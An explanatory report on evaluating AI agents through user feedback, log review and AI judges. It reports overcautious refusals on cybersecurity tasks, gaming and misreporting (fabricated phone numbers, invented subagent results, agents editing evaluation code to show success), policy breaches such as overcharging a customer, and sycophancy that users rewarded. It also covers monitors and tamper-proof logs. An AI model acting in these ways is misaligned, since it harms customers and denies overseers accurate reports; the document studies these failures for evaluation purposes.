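A rating depends on the standard the customer has in mind, which she rarely states. Asking her to choose between two answers avoids that problem. Tracking behaviour includes customers who never fill in a form, but evaluators have to guess the reasons for it. A customer who doesn't write again may have received her refund, or she may have given up and asked her bank to reverse the charge. An estimate of time saved is the hardest to get right, because it compares the time a task took with the time it would have taken without the system.

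### The case for trusting users

The argument that users are the best judges has three premises:

1. They know what they wanted.
2. They can see whether they got it.
3. They report what they saw without distortion.

If all three are true, a satisfied user is good evidence that the system met its intended objective. Estimating a success rate from user feedback also requires that the users who respond resemble those who don't, which is doubtful even for the largest collections of feedback. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that voting is voluntary on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where people compare AI models, so the data reflect who chose to use the site and who chose to vote.

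### What users wanted

The first premise holds up best. The airline's customer knows that she still needs her return flight, even if she never said so, and nobody writing a test could have known that. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of knowledge. People submit their own data and question to its platform, receive two complete analyses from unnamed models, and pick the better one. In four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes. A fixed answer key would work poorly for such tasks, because a question about data often has several sound answers.

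But a user's rating doesn't show whether the agent did what the airline intended. A thief with a stolen booking reference would give five stars to an agent that skipped the identity check.

Users' standards also change. Arena's visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In 14 pairs that came up often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Differences in the prompts didn't explain the change. Yet in 2024 the stronger model of a pair still won the same share of the votes that picked a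 winner.

People's comparisons stayed steady, but their absolute ratings became stricter. So the airline's agent may be as good as ever even if its average rating falls from 4.4 to 4.1 over a year. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift in each model's results by estimating it from the votes on other unchanged models. The airline could similarly have a panel of customers rate a few old conversations alongside the new ones.

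### What users can see

People often give work to an AI system because they lack the time or knowledge to do it, which also makes it hard for them to check the result. The best-known experiment on this problem, now dated, comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 45 people judged whether the results were correct, with three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program.

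| Task and source of the training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but they became better at defending wrong answers, for instance by inventing more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs also passed the simple tests that the evaluators wrote.

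Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the original study's training. The software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers never saw the passages, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. They reran only the version based on Arena votes, using full passages and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study.

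The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that normal training makes models misleading. Its results on human evaluators are still relevant to the second premise, because the evaluators approved 30% to 47% of the wrong answers even before the flawed training began.

People may also prefer the kind of help that serves them worse. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had participants judge whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in a plate of food. A simulated AI system recommended an answer and explained it, either by showing similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. Participants spotted the system's errors better when they saw similar plates, but they trusted and preferred the lists of ingredients.

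That system was a mock-up, but experiments with language models had similar results. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), participants answered 67% of questions correctly when the assistant was right and 25% when it was wrong, but their ratings of its justifications did not differ significantly between the two cases. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices debugged machine-learning programs with a language model's help. Those with a highly sycophantic model performed poorly, and most users didn't notice the sycophancy.

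### What users report

Even users who could judge the result may respond to something else, such as whether the system agreed with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one model under four sets of instructions with a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer. The model ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% in its most sycophantic version.

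Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. Their average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the version that had no special instructions. They also found the accurate version less respectful and less trustworthy. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with the model's help, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

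Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they did not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so a more polite tone might close some of the gap.

Other experiments also found that users favor AI systems that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. But in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level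 AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), perceived quality rose with mild validation and fell when validation became excessive.

Behaviour is open to the same distortion. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) measured how often real users objected to an assistant's replies, and had an AI judge decide whether the position in each reply was correct:

| | Assistant disagreed with the user | Assistant agreed |
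|---|---|---|
| Position correct | 19.3% | 7.2% |
| Position incorrect | 23.8% | 12.2% |

Disagreeing with the user raised the rate of objections by about 12 percentage points, while being wrong raised it by about 5. Correctness mattered more when a second AI judge labelled 150 of the disagreements. By its labels, users objected to 14% of the correct disagreements and 27% of the incorrect ones. Either way, if the airline counts every objection as an error, it will mark its agent down for correctly refusing refunds.

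### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had held sycophancy in check. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because a small group of users who had tried the model seemed to like it.

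The company later admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. A thumbs-up reflects how a user feels about an answer when it arrives, which may be long before they learn whether the advice was good. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar problem at Anthropic. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to Claude.ai conversations that could disempower them in ways they might later regret.

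User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the fault in GPT-4o within two days of the full release, and the company still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when users' ratings look good.

### Leaderboards built on votes

Arena ranks models by their votes, using a method called the Bradley–Terry model. Each model gets a score *R*, and the chance that model A beats model B in a decisive vote is

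P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) ÷ 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time. The score accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, which a simple win rate would not, but it still measures only voters' average preference. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* notes that most of the variation in accuracy on Arena lies between answers from the same model, so a high rank is weak evidence that a particular answer is right.

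Presentation is also associated with winning votes, and may influence them. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Answers with more bold text and a more varied vocabulary won more often, even after adjustment for length and for which model wrote them. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. But the adjusted ranking didn't agree better with outside benchmarks, which suggests that some features that look decorative are real signs of quality. On DSArena, reports with more figures and tables were also more likely to win, and the reason users gave most often for choosing a report was that it was more complete.

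Developers can also influence a ranking by choosing what to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and release only the best. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, by chance.

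Arena disputed much of this. It said its rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer, and that private testing helps companies find models that really are better. It estimated the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. Several of the critics disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

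Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 2026, still allows private testing of several versions of a model. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. That should remove most of the effect of luck, but a company can still train its models to suit Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues showed that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that an AI judge decides the winners on that benchmark, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

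### Developers' estimates of their own speed

People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial, run for METR, of 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

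| | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developers believed it had taken about 80. The measured result also came from the developers, who recorded how long they spent on each task but could not observe how long the same task would have taken without AI.

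The trial was small, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower, and its participants used early-2025 tools on software they knew unusually well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut completion time by an estimated 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, although both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged some people. METR's later pilot study avoided much of this problem by comparing two AI models, so nobody had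 to work without one.

A refusal to work without AI is behavioural feedback that clearly shows what developers prefer. It is weaker evidence that AI makes them faster, since the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was saving them time.

Developers' forecasts of how much AI will help may still be useful for comparing tasks. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, compared with 6% overall.

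In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor project. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

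Developers who say today that AI saves them time are probably right, unlike the group in the first trial, but they still can't reliably estimate how much time it saves.

### When to trust a customer's verdict

Users notice failures that no one thought to test for, as developers did when they challenged coding agents' false reports. Their feedback is strongest when they can see the result quickly, as with a phone that still doesn't work.

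The same airline customer can be an excellent witness to one part of the agent's work and a useless one to another:

| Question | When she can tell | Value of a rating at the end of the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent understand her request? | During the chat | High |
| Did it cancel Friday's flight? | Within minutes, if she checks her booking | Fairly high |
| Did the refund arrive? | Days later, from her bank statement | Low |
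| Is her return flight still booked? | Perhaps not until she checks in | Low |
| Did the agent follow the identity policy? | Probably never | None |

The timing of a survey can matter more than its wording. Suppose 100 customers ask an airline's AI system for refunds, and 90 of the refunds go through. At the end of the chat, all 100 customers believe their money is on its way. If the airline surveys them then and a tenth respond, it sees ten satisfied customers and a satisfaction rate of 100%. If it waits a month, perhaps a tenth of the customers who got their refunds respond, along with half of those who didn't. That gives nine satisfied customers and five angry ones, or 64%. Neither figure matches the true success rate of 90%, but with the later survey the airline at least learns about five refunds it needs to fix.

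A better approach is to wait until the refund should have arrived, then ask a random sample of customers "Has the money reached your account?" instead of "How satisfied are you?" and follow up with those who don't reply. Most people can answer that accurately whether or not they liked the agent. The airline can also count how many customers write again about the same booking. To find out whether the agent checked identity, the airline has to look at the agent's log, because an honest customer won't notice if the agent skipped the check.

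## Reviewing inputs, execution and outputs

An agent's log shows both the result and how the agent reached it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a benchmark evaluation. A company can apply the same method to its agent's daily work.

### What a full review covers

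| Part | What the reviewer needs | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Instructions, rules, tools, data and any human help | The customer's message, the identity policy, the booking tools |
| Execution | Each step and its result | The identity lookup and what it returned, the refund instruction and the payment system's reply |
| Outputs | The finished work and its grading | The closing message, the final booking record, the grader's verdict and reasons |

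It can be hard to work out what instructions an agent had, because they come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that supplies the model, and they can conflict. In one evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues describe, the benchmark called for the agent to abstain from some answers, while the scaffold encouraged it to return as much as possible. A reviewer who saw only the benchmark's instructions would have blamed the agent for not abstaining. Reviewers can also blame an agent for failures caused by missing tools. On one cybersecurity test, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing software packages that the default set-up lacked.

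Human help is also an input, and a headline result can omit it. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but people intervened five times. Apple's rules or a software crash made four of the interventions unavoidable. The fifth came when the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. Kapoor and colleagues point out that blaming the crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgment call, which is a good reason to publish the full list of interventions.

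The log of that run also shows that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the published app shows no sign of the fabrication.

A review of execution needs to check both that a required step took place and that the agent acted in line with its result. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long instructions, found that agents frequently ran a check that the rules required and then acted against its result. For example, the airline's log might show a refund issued after an identity lookup in which the details didn't match.

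Logs can also show why an agent failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results and rejected both. The logs showed that the agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and had finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also showed that subagents had invented or misrepresented results five times, and that the main agent had caught it every time.

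The record should include how outputs were graded, because the grading may be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues' paper on log analysis cites a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate one Claude model's performance by 16%, and a benchmark whose overly strict tolerance for numerical answers lowered another Claude model's score by 17%.

### One question through seven steps

Few people can read every log in full, so they need a procedure for finding what matters. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes one and applies it to a single question as an example. The researchers, several from the UK AI Security Institute, had run agents on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 cybersecurity puzzles.

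1. Define the purpose. They wanted to know whether anything had made the scores invalid.
2. Prepare the logs. They removed empty and incomplete runs and put the rest into a common format, which left 1,247 logs from four models.
3. Explore. Scores were unexpectedly low, so they read some of the failures. Agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals in other wording.
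4. Refine the question. "Is the evaluation sound?" became "Did agents fail because they refused?" The signs to look for were explicit refusals and evasions, such as drifting off to other work.
5. Build a scanner, which is a program or AI judge that looks for a pattern in every log. Theirs was an AI judge with a rubric, a written set of rules for assigning labels. The rubric had four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoided the task without saying so, and a persistent refusal in which it never tried.
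6. Validate the scanner. A researcher labelled logs by hand, and the scanner gave the same label in 99% of 400 samples. The review also exposed a gap in the rubric, because some agents had given up after claiming that a puzzle was unsolvable. The team added this to the definition of an indirect refusal.
7. Use the results. The team counted refusals for each model. It could also have rerun the affected puzzles, or tested whether refusals predicted failure.

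Which logs a reviewer reads by hand in the third step affects what they can discover. Failed runs reveal broken tools and refusals, but shortcuts are more likely to turn up in successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading runs that hit a limit or only just passed. When validating a scanner that reports only what it finds, reviewers should also read some of the logs it did not flag, to learn what it misses.

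The 99% agreement is high, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and one of the researchers supplied the labels. After changing the rubric, the team retested the scanner on the same labelled set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing the final rubric on logs that weren't used to refine it, because a rubric can otherwise fit too closely to the examples its makers read.

This recommendation is part of the third of four principles in their paper:

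- Decide what the analysis is meant to test. It might be whether the score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability would carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous.
- Confirm that the log contains the essential parts. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke the rules without the full set of rules it was given.
- Write a rubric and check its labels against human ones.
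- Measure how the labels relate to success and failure.

How much proof an analysis needs depends on its purpose. A reviewer who wants to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases needs only a few confirmed cases and should worry most about missing a case. Estimating how much refusals lower a score requires keeping both false alarms and misses low.

As an invented example of the last principle, suppose agents refused in 50 of 400 runs and passed 5 of those, while passing 210 of the other 350. Their success rates were 10% and 60%, a risk ratio of about 0.17. Agents may refuse more often on puzzles they couldn't have solved anyway, so refusals may have prevented fewer than the 25 extra passes that a 60% success rate would have given in those 50 runs. To find out, the researchers would have to rerun the same puzzles under conditions that prevent refusals.

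### Faults in half of tau-bench's airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, using logs from 13 models. They began with tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks on which the more capable models did relatively badly, since both patterns suggest a flaw in the task.

AI judges then compared failed runs with the policy and the answer key. A run pointed to a faulty task only if the agent had obeyed the written policy, had reasonably followed the customer's instructions, and had failed because of a problem in the benchmark. The researchers checked every task by hand and found faults in 25:

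| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key conflicts with policy | 9 | The key expected a cancellation that the policy did not allow |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The task did not specify which reservation to cancel |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price |

Removing these tasks raised the models' average pass^5, the chance of succeeding five times out of five, from 20.8% to 40.0%. Half of the tasks were faulty, so 20.8% is the midpoint between the average on the faulty tasks and the average on the rest. The models must therefore have averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

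However, the correction could only raise scores, because the researchers looked for faults in failed runs and would not have found tasks that agents passed undeservedly. The exact figure also depends on who reviews the tasks. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 faulty tasks, 20 of which were on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, enough to confirm that the benchmark had a serious problem, but they disagreed on the other nine.

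The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. An AI judge counted how often the agent gave in. It counted a violation only if the agent broke a clear rule after the customer pushed, and doing so gave the customer what she had asked for.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking policy about four times as often. The pass rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that wrongly refuses a refund and one that gives money to anyone who insists, although the airline would much prefer the first. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, and real customers may be more inventive than simulated ones.

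### Successes that broke the rules

*Beyond Task Completion* looks for corrupt successes, in which the end state is correct but the agent broke the rules or misinformed the user, by comparing what the agent saw, said and did:

| Comparison | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data it saw and what it said | Did it report the data correctly? | It gave a departure time of 5 p.m. when the record had 11 p.m. |
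| Policy and what it said | Did it describe the rules correctly? | It mentioned a 48-hour free cancellation period that did not exist |
| Policy and what it did | Did it follow the rules? | It switched to another payment method without asking |
| What it said and what it did | Did it do what it claimed? | It agreed to transfer the customer to a person but never did |

Two more checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and whether it answered her direct questions. A success counts as corrupt if it fails any of the six checks.

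The researchers ran three models four times on each of tau-bench's retail and airline tasks:

| Model and domain | Success rate | Success rate without violations | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
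| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, a company choosing between Kimi and Mistral by success rate would pick Mistral, which did worse once violations counted.

Some of the violations would have cost people money. In one run, Mistral's model quoted a customer $69 for a cabin upgrade, she agreed, and it charged her $209. The final booking matched the answer key, so the run passed. In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, but described her as a Gold member in its note to the human taking over. That person might have granted her compensation she wasn't entitled to. The benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and had not changed the database.

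Other runs passed by luck. Mistral's model promised to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow it to cancel, but the simulated customer ended the conversation before the model could act. In another run of the same task, GPT-5 refused the improper requests and offered the customer a new booking, which the policy permitted. She accepted, but the conversation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking. If it had, it would have failed, because the answer key allowed no change to the database. Reading the log revealed faults in both the benchmark and GPT-5, which had earlier tried to transfer the customer after she refused.

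GPT-5 was also the AI judge that labelled the violations, including those in its own runs. Dubois and colleagues warn that AI judges sometimes favour their own output, which is a concern here. The researchers manually checked a random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments and confirmed 134. They then analysed all 131 airline runs that the judge had labelled corrupt and confirmed 124 (95%).

This is good evidence that most of the labelled runs contained real violations. But the reviewers knew that the judge had flagged each of the 131 runs, so automation bias may have made them more likely to agree with it. Checking flagged runs also can't reveal violations that the judge missed. If the judge was lenient towards GPT-5, the 27% figure is too low.

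Estimates from other studies vary widely, partly because they count different things. In *Willful Disobedience*, 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score broke at least one procedural rule. But one rule prohibited messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time. Agents broke it in 128 of 140 runs, which may not have affected the customer. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) found policy violations in 123 of 164 runs by one small model and 151 of 163 by another, counting both failed and successful runs. A study by Rabinovich and colleagues, cited in Im's *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), counted individual changes to the database and found that between 8% and 17% of them violated policy although the final state was correct.

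A company should therefore decide which rules matter before it counts violations, and report the serious ones separately. The six checks in *Beyond Task Completion* make no such distinction, so an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised charge does. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

### Three objections to reviewing logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis would still be necessary with better benchmarks, because nobody can foresee every shortcut. They are responding to the view that a pass could be trusted without the logs if every task were sound and every grader accurate. Agents have found puzzle answers in online blogs and taken bug fixes from later versions of the code they were meant to repair. Luo and colleagues found that even a known shortcut can be hard to block.

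The objection is much stronger for work that a program can check completely. If a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof, how an agent found it doesn't affect whether it is correct. It also makes sense to turn review findings into automatic checks. Once the airline knows that its agent sometimes skips the identity lookup, it can use a program to search every log for refunds issued without one, and its reviewers can look for problems that nobody has noticed yet.

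Another objection is that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded, and evaluators shouldn't prescribe the route. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. A success that depended on a leaked answer won't recur when there is no answer to find, and a dangerous step that had no consequences during the test may have them next time.

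Still, evaluators shouldn't penalise every departure from the steps they expected. While the agent in the App Store experiment waited for Apple's decision, it found a cheaper way to check for news, unprompted, and its running costs fell from $35 an hour to $3. Some rule violations may also be harmless, such as sending a message and calling a tool together when the rules forbid it. Before counting a violation, a reviewer should be able to name the harm that the rule prevents.

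The most practical objection to log analysis is that long logs require AI judges with complicated rubrics, which themselves need evaluating, and that the money might be better spent on more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues respond that finding one specified behaviour in a log is much easier than completing a task of a thousand steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still read logs competently. They also argue that an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs.

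The refusal scanner worked well, but Im found that an AI judge passed at least 10 of 11 simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent had made a forbidden change to the database, even when the judge had the policy. A stronger judge still passed 6. A simple program caught all 11 by flagging any log that recorded a change when the task called for none. But the program relied on the benchmark's answer key, and a company has no such key for a new customer's request.

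This objection is stronger for some questions than for others. An evaluator can settle whether a refund came before an identity check by looking at two log entries. Dubois and colleagues recommend that scanners cite the passages behind each label so that a person can check them in this way. But people can read the same passages and still disagree about what they mean. In the research experiment, Kirgis and colleagues could not agree whether the agents had lacked creativity, lacked judgment or become fixated on an early idea. Some of these researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that they may have noticed failures more readily when those failures fitted their expectations.

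### Violations that a log can hide

Even a careful reviewer can miss a violation if the relevant facts are not in the log. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes cases where the right decision depends on information the agent never saw, such as who a recipient is or where a document came from. Suppose the airline's fraud team has blocked refunds to an account, but the agent's tools don't show the block. The agent confirms the customer's identity and refunds the fare, and nothing in the log looks wrong. The reviewer would need the fraud team's records to find the problem. Reviewers also need to search separately for effects that happen outside the log.

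*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that a workflow may satisfy every individual check and still break the policy as a whole, so a review that judges each step separately can miss the violation. If the airline's agent may refund up to $200 without approval, it could send three refunds of $150 for the same booking, and each would pass. To catch this, the reviewer has to add up the refunds across the run, and perhaps across several conversations with the same customer.

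### Cost, privacy and protection from the agent

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that its researchers spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs for the two rejected papers. Logs of long runs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and Kapoor and colleagues warn that no single analysis is guaranteed to find everything of interest. An airline with thousands of requests a day can run simple programs on every log but can fully review only a sample.

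A sample has to be fairly large to catch rare violations. Suppose the agent skips the identity check in 1 refund out of 100. A random sample of 100 logs has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. The airline can improve its chances of catching a violation by also reviewing logs that look suspicious, as long as it leaves them out when it estimates how common the violation is.

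Reviews also come too late to prevent harm. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the invented phone number only after the agent had sent it to Apple. They recommend adding a second AI system that monitors the agent as it works and flags anything unusual.

Customer-service logs contain names, addresses and payment details. Dubois and colleagues advise filtering out sensitive information when preparing the logs, but this can remove evidence a reviewer needs. If the airline deletes every name and booking reference, nobody can tell whether the customer's details matched the record. Giving each name its own code, and using that code wherever the name appears, would protect the customer and still let a reviewer compare the two.

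Developers may also want to keep logs private to protect trade secrets, or to stop a benchmark's answers from leaking into training data. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymising the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Even researchers who favour full publication can't always publish everything. In the research experiment, the team withheld the detailed logs of the agent's work on one of the two papers because the human version was still unpublished, so outsiders can't yet check that part of the analysis.

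A log is trustworthy only if the agent can't change it. METR has documented agents that modified evaluation code so that it reported success however they performed, and an agent with that much access might be able to edit its log too. Software outside the agent's control should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't reach it. The airline should also keep the payment system's record of the refund.

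Even an intact log contains a good deal of self-report, because it includes the agent's messages and any reasoning it wrote down. A message saying "identity confirmed" is proof only that the agent wrote those words, so the reviewer still has to find the lookup and compare its result with what the customer provided.

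## Using AI judges to grade AI work

An AI judge in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* takes about four seconds to grade a conversation, so it can grade more than 20,000 a day, far more than people could read. But the judges in that study were barely better than chance at spotting false successes. Other judges have done far better, largely because they had better evidence or a more precise question to answer.

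### What a judge sees and returns

To set up a judge, an evaluator writes a prompt containing the agent's work and a question about it. The question may be as short as "Did the agent complete the task?" or come with a detailed rubric. The judge replies with a verdict, often with its reasons and a number for how confident it is. What it can check depends on what the evaluator gives it:

| The judge gets | What it can check about a refund |
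|---|---|
| The request and the agent's closing message | Whether the message answers the customer |
| The full log | Whether the agent looked up her identity before sending the refund instruction |
| The log and access to the payment ledger | Whether the money went out |

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares six ways of judging agents that operate phones. One shows the judge only the final screen. Another splits the task into sub-goals and checks the sequence of screenshots for each one. A third, borrowed from web agents, has the judge separately assess success, side effects, the choice of actions and whether the agent kept repeating the same steps.

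Evaluators test a judge on work whose correct labels they already have, from people or from a program. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), for example, has a judge label every step of runs that can last hundreds of steps, and compares its labels with human ones. Two scores are common in such tests. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's flags that are right, with recall, the share of faulty items it flags:

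F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faulty and sound items. AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

A judge can get a high F1 score even if it can't tell faulty runs from sound ones. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a small model that flagged 397 of 400 runs as faulty, including all 100 that had nothing wrong with them. Its F1 was still 0.85 because the other 300 runs were faulty.

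### Confident closings and word counts

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* gave five judges a sample of 295 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench. It measured how well they separated false successes from real ones, with roughly 100 of each. Some of the AUROC scores were:

| Judge | Whole conversation | Closing message removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
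| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | – |

The specification, which the agent never saw, listed the actions the agent should have taken. Three other prompts gave the judge a checklist, told it to go through the conversation turn by turn, or removed everything the agent had said. None scored above 0.61.

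Confident wording swayed the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher when a conversation included phrases such as "has been processed" than when the agent admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. Some of that gap is reasonable, since an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. The wording of the closing message also can't be the whole problem, because removing that message helped only a little.

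Much simpler programs did better. They count words and pairs of words, and learn from labelled conversations which ones are typical of a false success. On tasks that were not in the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83, though they had an advantage over the judges, which received no labelled examples. When the researchers trained the programs on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the best program back to 0.83.

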